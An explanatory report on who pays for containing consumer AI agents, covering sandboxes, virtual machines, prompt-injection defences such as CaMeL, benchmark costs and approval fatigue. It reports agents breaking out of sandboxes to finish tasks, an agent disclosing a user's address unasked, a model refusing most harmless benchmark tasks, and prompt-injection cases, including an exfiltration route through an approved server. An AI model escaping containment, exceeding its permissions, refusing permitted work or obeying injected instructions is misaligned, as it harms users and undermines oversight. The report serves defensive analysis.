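# Who pays for containing consumer AI agents, and how cost shapes the safety choices people make

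## What are consumer agents, and what does containing one involve?

A consumer agent is an AI system that acts for a private person through their accounts, devices or money, often over many steps without supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after giving an answer, an agent keeps working toward a goal until it reaches it or runs out of ways to try. The software around its language model lets it open web pages, fill in forms, run code and send messages. This access makes the agent useful but also lets it do damage, so the companies that supply agents, called vendors, use containment, which means technical limits on what an agent can reach or do that hold whatever it tries. The people who pay for containment may not be the ones who pay for the harm it fails to prevent.

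Booking a trip shows how much access a useful agent needs. Suppose a woman going to a friend's wedding in Lisbon gives her agent access to her mail, a web browser and her payment card. The agent searches her mail for the invitation to find the date and place. It compares fares on airline and hotel sites, enters her name and passport number, and pays. Then it mails the itinerary to her friend. If the agent couldn't read her mail, she would have to supply the dates herself. It would also have to stop at the checkout page if it didn't have her card, and the fare might be gone by the time she took over. Booking travel is an ordinary use of an agent, and Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the launch announcement for one of the main products, gives it as an example of what the agent can do.

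### The main products in late 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on", meaning they keep working when the user is away. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In one everyday example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. At first, individuals needed the ChatGPT Pro plan, which starts at $100, as Keverenge (2026) noted in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month, as Bonifacic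 (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that the initial release was limited because the feature was compute-intensive, according to her *Dots opens up* (2026). OpenAI says efficiency gains made the cheaper offer possible.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, launched Muse three weeks before dots appeared. Muse runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Meta says the service is free for most of what people need, and it sells subscriptions to those who want more. The market research firm Sensor Tower counted 2.5 million downloads in the first 13 days (Columbus, *Meta patched Muse's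 zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, 2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many people connected a mailbox or a card.

Claude Cowork, from the AI company Anthropic, does general office work on the user's desktop computer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the user picks a folder, and any code the agent writes runs inside a virtual machine that can reach that folder and no other files on the computer. The user therefore supplies the memory and processor time for the isolation, whereas Meta and OpenAI supply the machines that isolate their agents.

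OpenClaw is self-hosted, so the user takes on even more. Users install it, keep it running on a computer they choose, and arrange any isolation themselves. OpenAI has published an account of how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally. The company uses sandboxes (restricted environments in which a program can touch only the files, network addresses and functions it has been given), automatic review, identities for the agents, and monitoring, which few households could build.

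### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. The party best placed to prevent the harm differs for each, which matters for who pays.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. For example, a traveller asks for the cheapest fare but forgets to mention that her plans may change, so the agent does what she asked and buys a non-refundable ticket.

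Model misbehavior means a harmful action that nobody requested. An agent might read "3/5" on a European invitation as March 5 instead of May 3 and buy a flight for the wrong date. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a person on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person to come over. Anthropic doubts that this kind of harm will fade as models improve. In its experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. It has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to complete a task.

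Prompt injection is an attack specific to agents, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads lead it to act against its user. A language model receives the user's request, a hotel's web page and a stranger's email all as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which text carries the user's authority. When the traveller's agent opens a hotel listing to check the price, the page may contain instructions written for the agent. If the agent follows them, it may send her private mail to a stranger while it goes on comparing rooms. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its defences against prompt injection reduce the risk, "but they do not eliminate it."

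A single incident can involve several of these sources of harm. In February 2026, during a security exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude, working as an agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but contained instructions to send stored login details to an outsider. Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. It is not obvious whether to attribute such a loss to the employee, the agent or the attacker, but anyone writing a rule about who pays has to decide.

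### Limits that hold and checks that help

Vendors reduce these risks by isolating the agent's environment, limiting its network access and credentials, checking its actions with a second model, and asking the user to approve actions. Isolation and access limits are containment in the strict sense because, if the vendor has built them correctly, they hold however badly the model behaves. A second model or a human reviewer can be wrong, so their checks only make harm less likely.

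Isolation protects the files outside an agent's virtual machine, but it does much less to protect the user's money. If the traveller's agent goes wrong, it cannot reach her photographs and tax records unless she has put them in the virtual machine too. She has deliberately connected it to her mailbox and card account, which sit on other companies' computers, so it can still buy the wrong ticket however well the machine is sealed. Anthropic likewise cautions that Cowork's design confines damage to the chosen folder only until the user adds connectors, which are links to outside services.

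Network limits restrict where an agent can send and fetch data. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, is a severe example. It turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (long automated searches), according to Constantin's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (2026). The user gets stored copies of pages instead, which may be out of date, according to The News International's *OpenAI launches Lockdown Mode to block prompt injection attacks* (2026). The setting would protect the traveller's mail well, but the agent could not book her a seat, because booking requires a live page.

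A milder approach is to allow only approved addresses, but its safety depends on what can be done through them. Cowork's list had to include Anthropic's own servers, because the product cannot work without them. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the data through because the address was approved. Anthropic has since added a second filter, which rejects any request to those servers that does not carry the virtual machine's own token. Hard limits can therefore fail too, but through gaps that engineers can find and close, unlike the failures of a model that usually behaves well.

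Credentials are the passwords, tokens and card numbers that open an account. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes two tradeoffs for a Microsoft agent that manages cloud services. Human review improves safety but limits how much an agent can do alone, and credentials that stay valid preserve its independence but add risk. Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software around it. Consumer vendors do something similar when they let an agent use a credential without seeing it. OpenAI says that a password from the 1Password manager never reaches the model. Muse can pay through Link, a service that generates a single-use card number so that the real one stays hidden.

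This is useful, but it protects the secret more than the account. As Xcelcor points out, a dot stays signed in to a site until the session expires, so the user approves the login only once. An agent that someone has misled can still act in the open session. A single-use card number is worthless to a thief after the purchase, but it doesn't stop the agent from booking a flight on the wrong day. To limit the damage, a vendor has to restrict what the agent can do. Muse lets people choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it. When dots do background research unasked, they use read-only tools, so they cannot send messages, change connected apps or control a browser.

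Meta and OpenAI both add a second check. Meta's Muse shares its virtual machine with a separate agent called the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise lists a separate check before dots act. Software can make it impossible to bypass such a check, but a model still judges what to let through. For comparison, Anthropic reports that an automatic reviewer in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they happen, so it misses about one in six. Training the main model to resist manipulation also reduces the risk without eliminating it. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt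 over 100 attempts. Even at the single-attempt rate, which is a low risk for one user, an attacker whose page was read by 100,000 agents could expect about 100 successes.

The last measure is the approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Muse shows one before sending an email or making a purchase, and dots show one before paying. How much protection a prompt gives depends on whether the user considers it carefully and can judge what it asks. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of prompts and gave each one less attention as the number grew, a decline known as approval fatigue. The traveller can see that a ticket has the wrong date on it, but she probably can't judge a line of computer code. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork, whose typical user is not a programmer, a fixed boundary instead of relying on prompts. For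 a few actions OpenAI goes further and requires the user to take over and change a password or transfer money personally. This requirement is a hard limit if software outside the model enforces it, and otherwise a strong tendency the model has learned.

The measures can partly replace one another. Anthropic observes that a tight boundary allows looser supervision, so a vendor that spends more on isolation can interrupt its users less. Either choice still takes computing or people's attention.

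### Who could pay, and in what form

Five parties could end up carrying part of the cost. In the travel example they are these:

| Party | Who it is here | What prevention can cost it | What harm can cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The traveller | Subscription, hardware, time spent on prompts, bookings the agent cannot finish | A useless ticket, exposed mail |
| Vendor | The company that supplies the agent | Computers, checking models, engineers, customers who prefer a freer rival | Refunds, legal claims, lost trust |
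| Model provider | The company that makes the model, if the vendor does not | Training and testing against manipulation | Legal claims, lost business |
| Account holder institution | The bank, airline or mail service whose account the agent operates | Fraud checks, rules for agents, sales it turns away | Refunds, disputes, staff time |
| Third parties | The friend whose letters are in the mailbox | Usually nothing | Exposed letters, fraud that makes use of them |

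For dots, Muse and Cowork, the vendor and the model provider are the same company. A person who runs OpenClaw does much of the vendor's work and may depend on a model provider that has no say in the setup. The institutions that hold a user's accounts can also refuse to take part. TechSpot reports that Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, saying the agent did not identify itself properly, and that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

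Containing an agent takes money and time and makes the agent less useful, and any harm it does brings further losses. Users see a price only for the subscription. Meta pays for the virtual machine when people use Muse for free, while a vendor that charges can pass its costs on to customers. Users spend time reading prompts and reviewing the record of what the agent did, which Xcelcor advises dot users to review once a week. They also lose some of the agent's usefulness, as when Lockdown Mode prevents it from making a booking. These three burdens apply whether or not anything would have gone wrong, while losses from harm come later, affect few people, and sometimes fall on someone who never used an agent.

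Three terms from economics describe what can go wrong with this arrangement. An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it, as when the friend's letters leak because the traveller connected her mailbox. Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear the loss; a traveller whose bank refunds every mistaken ticket has less reason to read the prompt before she approves it. A default setting applies unless the user changes it, so it determines which optional limits a traveller has if she never opens the settings menu.

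## What does containment cost in computing, hardware and unfinished tasks?

Isolating a consumer agent adds little delay, because the language model takes much longer to respond than a sandbox does to start. The bigger drawbacks are that virtual machines hold memory even when the agent is idle, checks on what the agent reads and does need extra model calls, and an agent that can't reach something it needs may leave its task unfinished. Who notices these drawbacks depends on who runs the agent. A ChatGPT subscriber gets a cloud computer for her dot as part of the plan, while someone who runs OpenClaw at home may have to buy a computer.

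### From a sandbox to a separate computer

Programs reach files, memory and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox adds the least overhead of any form of isolation because it only adds rules to the existing kernel. Wang and Zheng (2026) describe one for Linux in *Sandlock*. The user lists the folders and network addresses a program may use, and the sandbox blocks the rest. On an ordinary workstation with 8 GB of memory, the sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start time, and a database ran as fast inside it as outside. Rules about particular websites add slightly more overhead because a supervising program has to handle each message. They raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds, which nobody would notice in an agent that waits a second for its model.

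A container gives the program its own set of files and its own view of the system, but uses the host's kernel. Docker, a common container system, took roughly a quarter of a second to start, about 44 times as long as Sandlock on the same workstation, and the database handled only about 76% as many requests under Docker. The delay matters if an agent runs dozens of commands a minute and opens a new container for each, but hardly at all if it keeps one container open. A first start can be much slower. *Readie* (2026) measured 17.4 seconds for a container whose files were not yet on the machine, including 15 seconds to download and unpack them. Restoring a saved snapshot with common software already loaded took under half a second. A vendor can prepare such snapshots once for all its users.

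NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that code inside a sandbox or container can exploit a kernel flaw and take over the whole computer. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads. The model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly have noticed either.

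A virtual machine has its own kernel. Small virtual machines, called microVMs, start quickly. Wang and Zheng list a start time of about 100 milliseconds for the microVM Firecracker, less than Docker needs, but they did not measure Firecracker themselves. According to *Tide* (2026), platforms that host agents give each agent its own microVM because a single host serves many customers and a shared kernel would be too weak a boundary between them.

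Memory is the scarce resource for microVMs. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) that about 90% of its sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, which lets many of them share one physical machine. Memory is harder to share because a virtual machine tends to keep memory it no longer needs when its own operating system isn't short of it, and this waste grows the longer the virtual machine stays open. DeepSeek uses these sandboxes to train agents, and a consumer agent that keeps a browser open all day could well use more processor capacity and memory.

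A full virtual machine boots a complete operating system, but NVIDIA, which recommends virtualization for agents, says the overhead is often modest next to that of the model calls. Some things people do on their own computers also don't work inside a virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what a user could do inside five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Apple computers. Two sandboxes passed 19 tests each, and the other three passed 12 each. The tests cover only the obstacles the researchers chose to look for.

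The last step is a separate physical computer. It shares no kernel or disk with the user's own machine and loses no speed to virtualization, but someone has to buy it and keep it updated.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three of these methods in its own products, and its May 2026 account of them includes a table of what each one costs. This version puts Anthropic's entries in plainer words:

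| | claude.ai (running code in a chat) | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Container on Anthropic's servers, with gVisor | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Booting a full virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user | Not applicable | Must understand computer commands | Not applicable |
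| Reach of damage | The container | The local working folder | The folder the user shared |

The container on the server is the safest option for users, but it also limits the agent most. Claude can't see the user's own files there, and whatever it creates disappears when the session ends. Claude Code works directly on the user's computer with little delay, but it sometimes needs permission to run a command, so the user has to be able to understand commands. Cowork avoids this by running a second operating system on the user's machine. Calling the user's judgment "not applicable" there is a little generous, because the user still chooses what to share and connect.

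Cowork's virtual machine also made the product less reliable. In the first version the whole agent ran inside it, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent loop, which calls the model and chooses the next step, to the user's ordinary system and kept only code execution inside the machine. Now Claude can still answer when the machine fails, and can help the user find the fault. Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the code can reach. But in the original design nothing outside the machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception, and the new design gives up at least part of that advantage.

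Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These small programs link the agent to other software on the computer. Updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them, and some needed to work with a database on the user's own system. They now run like any other program the user installs.

Isolation can also interfere with other security tools. Many companies use endpoint detection software to monitor their computers for signs of intrusion. This software detects Cowork as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A home antivirus program that monitors what other programs do would presumably have the same limitation, and most households have no administrator to read the logs.

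### What checks cost

Blocking a connection takes almost no computing power, but the agent may need that connection to finish its task. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent harmless tasks in a sandbox without network access. It completed 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, and every failed run involved uploading a file to an approved service. When the researchers let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that hid a secret in a request to the same service. Their tests were small and used one model, but Cowork's network filter failed in much the same way.

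Vendors therefore add checks that inspect content, and these usually need more computing. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 published defences increase the computing an agent uses, and 18 of them rely heavily on a second language model. Such a check runs each time the agent reads a page or calls a tool, so it uses more computing on longer tasks. Anthropic says that inspecting tool results as they arrive adds delay, though it doesn't say how much, and that a small, fast model can do the inspection.

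Researchers often measure the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. They run the tasks with and without hidden malicious instructions and count the tasks completed and the attacks that succeed. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used it to test a "sanitizer", a second model that removes suspicious instructions from everything a tool returns before the agent sees it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 58% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. Adding a filter that strips unnecessary private details from what the agent sends out lowered completion further, to 58%, because it sometimes deleted information the task needed. The researchers warn that AgentDojo's standard attacks are weak, so the zero is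 weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

Other checks leave far more tasks unfinished. In *CT0* (2026), a guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a rule-based check on banking tasks. The check reduced successful attacks from 4.3% to 0.5% and task completion from 86.6% to 79.7%, which seems a fair trade. A cruder filter, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need, stopped every attack in the same test but left completion at 25%. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues had earlier tried that filter with GPT-4o on all four settings, the agent still completed 73% of tasks. The number of tasks left unfinished evidently depends on the model and the task as well as on the defence.

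Few vendors publish the error rates of the checks in their products. Anthropic does for Claude Code, whose automatic reviewer blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If these errors were independent, a job with 100 harmless commands would have about a one in three chance of being blocked at least once. Far fewer than a third of such jobs would fail, because the agent can often find another way to finish.

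### How CaMeL works, and what it costs

Some defences change how the agent itself works instead of checking it from outside. The best known is CaMeL, from a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. Its premise is that text from a stranger should never be able to change the agent's plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example similar to this one. Suppose the traveller on her way to Lisbon tells her agent to find her friend's address in the latest email and send the itinerary there.

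1. A first model, called the privileged model, sees her request but not her mail. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts an address and sends the itinerary to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the first model.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or buy anything, whatever the email tells it to do.
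4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from an email, and anything the program derives from the address inherits that label.
5. Before the itinerary goes out, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask her first.

An attacker who plants instructions in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote it never read those instructions. The attacker could still trick the second model into returning a false address. The two-model design Willison proposed in 2023 left this gap open, and CaMeL closes it with the labels and policies.

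The main drawback is that the first model has to plan the whole task before seeing any data. If the airline's page turns out to require a seat choice before payment, an ordinary agent chooses a seat, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking them through. If the policies are too strict, the user has to answer more approval prompts.

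CaMeL also makes the agent process more text. Model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and Debenedetti and colleagues report that on the median task CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. CaMeL also completed fewer tasks. Singh and Srinivasa cite the original result, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests with other models found much larger losses than this seven-point drop, which seems small in return for a strong guarantee.

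The largest of these tests used small models of the kind that can run on a home computer. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran AgentDojo on 15 models whose weights anyone can download, 13 of them small, and averaged the results:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
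| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT have the agent's own model write a list of permissions or a plan, which ordinary software then enforces. If a small model writes a bad list, attacks get through. CaMeL has the model write a program instead, and a bad program doesn't run. This happened in up to 68% of attempts on one model, and each repair uses more tokens. As a result, CaMeL stayed secure on these small models but completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens.

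CapLite, which Xu and colleagues designed in response, leaves security decisions to fixed rules instead of the model. The agent can send, pay or book only if the recipient, amount or other key detail appears in the user's own request. This takes little computing and is very secure, but it is awkward for consumer tasks. A traveller who asks for "the cheapest hotel near the church" hasn't named the hotel, so CapLite would have to ask her to confirm it. In the tests nobody answered such questions, so these tasks counted as failures, but they made up only 8–12% of all failures. Many more failures came from bad planning by the small model.

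### Has the penalty shrunk?

It has for strong models, though less than one might hope. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and ran each agent with and without CaMeL. These are the shares of harmless tasks the teams completed:

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | −13.4 |
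| Claude Fable 5, leaving out refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | −6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | −40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | −34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | −14.4 |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even though they contained no attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a test of attacks. Its row therefore covers only the other 45. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21. The margins of error are mostly between 6 and 10 points, so the exact order of the models means little, but most of the older models lost far more than the newer ones on the AgentDojo tasks. OpenAI launched dots on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any of these models and may lose fewer points.

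The smaller penalty needs two qualifications. First, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures include the penalty from fixing the plan in advance but not from the checks in step 5, and a product would need both. Second, the measured benefit shrank too, because none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. A vendor that looked only at AgentDojo would conclude that CaMeL lowers the score by 13 points without improving security. But the researchers caution that stronger attacks, tailored to the model, have succeeded against every leading model that others have tested.

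AgentDojo probably understates the difficulty for agents that work through a screen, as dots and Muse do when they use a browser. An agent that calls a booking service directly gets a predictable response, while one that clicks through a website has to plan for pop-ups, changed layouts and buttons that don't respond. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of work. The average plan needed 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

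Other designs give mixed results. *SecureClaw* (2026) lets the agent choose each step as it goes. It completed 59 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, though it let a few attacks through. In *SPA* (2026), rules about where information may flow cut task completion from 53% to 29%. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a limit to how much of the usefulness lost to such rules a group of agents can recover through better arrangement alone.

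The most encouraging result comes from a system that gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action. The system, described in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before every action. If an agent that is reordering a shirt tries to buy diet pills because of instructions in an email advertisement, the system blocks the purchase because the product didn't come from the user's order history. It then sends the agent a message stating which rule it broke and where to find the right product. On a benchmark of shopping, programming and everyday tasks, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 61% of its tasks, more than it did with no defence.

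When the system simply stopped the agent at the first violation, task completion fell by 36.2% compared with no defence. With a generic warning it fell by 10.5%, and with a specific one it rose by 6.5%. A large part of the loss therefore came from blocking the agent without telling it why. However, the rules were specific to each task. A language model wrote them from examples that the researchers had corrected by hand, and the researchers checked its output. No vendor could check new rules for every task its customers request. The rules are also sometimes wrong, and one of the five models completed fewer office tasks with the system because its rules were too strict.

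### One household's yearly bill

A household can isolate an agent in several ways. SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running programs on rented servers, has a guide to isolating OpenClaw that gives prices for two of them. A Mac mini, a small desktop computer that many OpenClaw users have bought for this purpose, starts at $599. A rented server with two processors and 4 GB of memory costs 3–5 cents an hour. The electricity estimate below assumes that the Mac mini draws 10 watts on average and that power costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

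| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost per year | Does it include the AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or container on a computer the household owns | Nothing to buy | $0 | No |
| Dedicated Mac mini, kept three years | $599 ÷ 3, plus $16 for electricity | About $215 | No |
| Rented server, always on | 8,760 hours at 3–5 cents | $263–438 | No |
| Rented server, four hours a day | 1,460 hours at 3–5 cents | $44–73, plus storage | No |
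| ChatGPT Plus with a dot | 12 × $20 | $240 | Yes |
| Muse, free version | | $0 | Yes, within limits |

SkyPilot says an always-on server costs less than $30 a month, but at its own top rate it would cost about $37. SkyPilot recommends renting, which is what its tool is for. Renting suits people who want to try an agent or use it for a few hours a day, but the Mac mini is cheaper for an agent that runs day and night for three years.

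The subscription is better value than it looks in the table, because the $240 covers the model and everything else in ChatGPT Plus. A household that already pays for Plus gets the isolated computer at no extra charge. The OpenClaw user pays a model provider on top of the hardware, and a defence like CaMeL could cost her more than the computer. If she spends $10 a month on model calls and the defence multiplies her tokens by 2.8, she pays an extra $18 a month, or $216 a year. She could avoid that bill by running a small model on her own computer, but small models lost most of their usefulness under CaMeL.

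### Fixed costs and costs per user

A vendor can offer isolation so cheaply partly because much of the expense doesn't depend on how many people use the product. Engineers design the virtual machine, test it against attacks and repair it once for all users. CaMeL, for example, needs a description of what every tool returns, because the first model has to write its program without seeing any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a modest, one-time job. It would be a big job for the more than 4,000 apps that dots can connect to, but the work would be the same for ten thousand users or ten million. If Meta had spent an illustrative $10 million on engineering Muse's isolation, that would come to $4 for each of its first 2.5 million downloads. Someone who sets up OpenClaw alone has to choose the isolation, configure it and keep it updated for a single user.

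Other costs rise with each user: processor time, memory, storage and the model calls that checks require. Vendors have to economise on these. At the prices SkyPilot quotes, an always-on server for each ChatGPT Plus subscriber would cost $263–438 a year, more than the $240 the subscriber pays, before OpenAI had paid for any model use. OpenAI presumably spends far less, since it buys computing in bulk and can pack many idle machines onto one host, as DeepSeek does. According to TechSpot, OpenAI gave subscribers one dot at no extra charge at launch, which suggests it expected to be able to afford this on the more expensive plans that had access then. Vendors may also have commercial reasons to absorb part of the cost.

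Outsiders can't easily tell how much computing and hardware containment uses, or how many tasks it leaves unfinished. Anthropic's table describes overhead in words and gives no start-up times or memory use. OpenAI and Meta don't appear to have published how much memory each agent's computer has, how long it stays on, or how much of the model's work goes into checks such as Muse's Sentinel. None of the three seems to have reported how many ordinary tasks its agent fails to finish because a protection stopped it. Anthropic's 0.4% figure comes closest, but it counts commands in a programming tool rather than unfinished consumer tasks, such as booking a flight.

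## What do people do when safe use costs time, attention or money?

People who use agents approve nearly every request, and many turn the requests off when they get too many. In experiments, people will pay more for a safer device if a label tells them it is safer, but a small discount can persuade them to give up some privacy. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are harmless and reading every one takes many hours a year. Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who see far more approval prompts than someone using an agent to book a flight, though a few recent studies also tested ordinary users.

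### What an approval rate can show

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. Users approved about 93% of requests in Anthropic's earlier data and 97% by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who stopped every harmful request and mistakenly rejected 2% of the harmless ones would approve about 97% of all requests, the same share as someone who rejected 3% at random without reading any. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also says users don't approve whatever appears on the screen, since they reject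 39% of the plans Claude shows them. But people can reject a plan because they would do the job differently, so the 39% figure is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

People may approve an agent's requests because they are careless or because the requests are harmless. To tell the difference, a researcher has to know which requests are harmful and compare how often people approve each kind, which in practice means planting some harmful ones. It also helps to record how long people spend on each prompt and whether they catch fewer harmful requests as a session goes on.

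The ways people avoid approval prompts are better evidence that they find them too burdensome. New users of Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do this roughly twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more while it works. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when the agent goes off track. The Decoder thinks the increase in interruptions is small. Intervening this way works only if users notice the agent going wrong, and Anthropic expects that to get harder as agents write more complicated commands.

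In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had exempted a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Using a sandbox is a safer way to avoid permission prompts than switching them off. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why people might switch the prompts off instead. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and it breaks when a task needs the network, whereas switching off the prompts takes one command and no upkeep.

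Programmers describe the same tradeoff. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and people are probably less careful than they say.

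In the survey, 82.2% of people also said they were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment. This makes sense for a programmer, because the sandbox limits what a bad command can damage. But the traveller's mailbox and card are outside the sandbox, so she may end up less safe if it reassures her into approving more. Of the practitioners surveyed, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, yet email access is one of the main permissions consumer agents request.

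*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed choice. The study can't show how many people switched off the prompts and came to no harm, because they had nothing to report.

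### What happens when someone plants a harmful request

In the largest such test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the request early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approving such a command strongly suggests carelessness, as does the lower refusal rate after many prompts.

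Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so adding their decisions to the reviewer's would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Still, the testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing prompts with its reviewer. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic had earlier called automatic review "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, though few of the testers seem to have done so.

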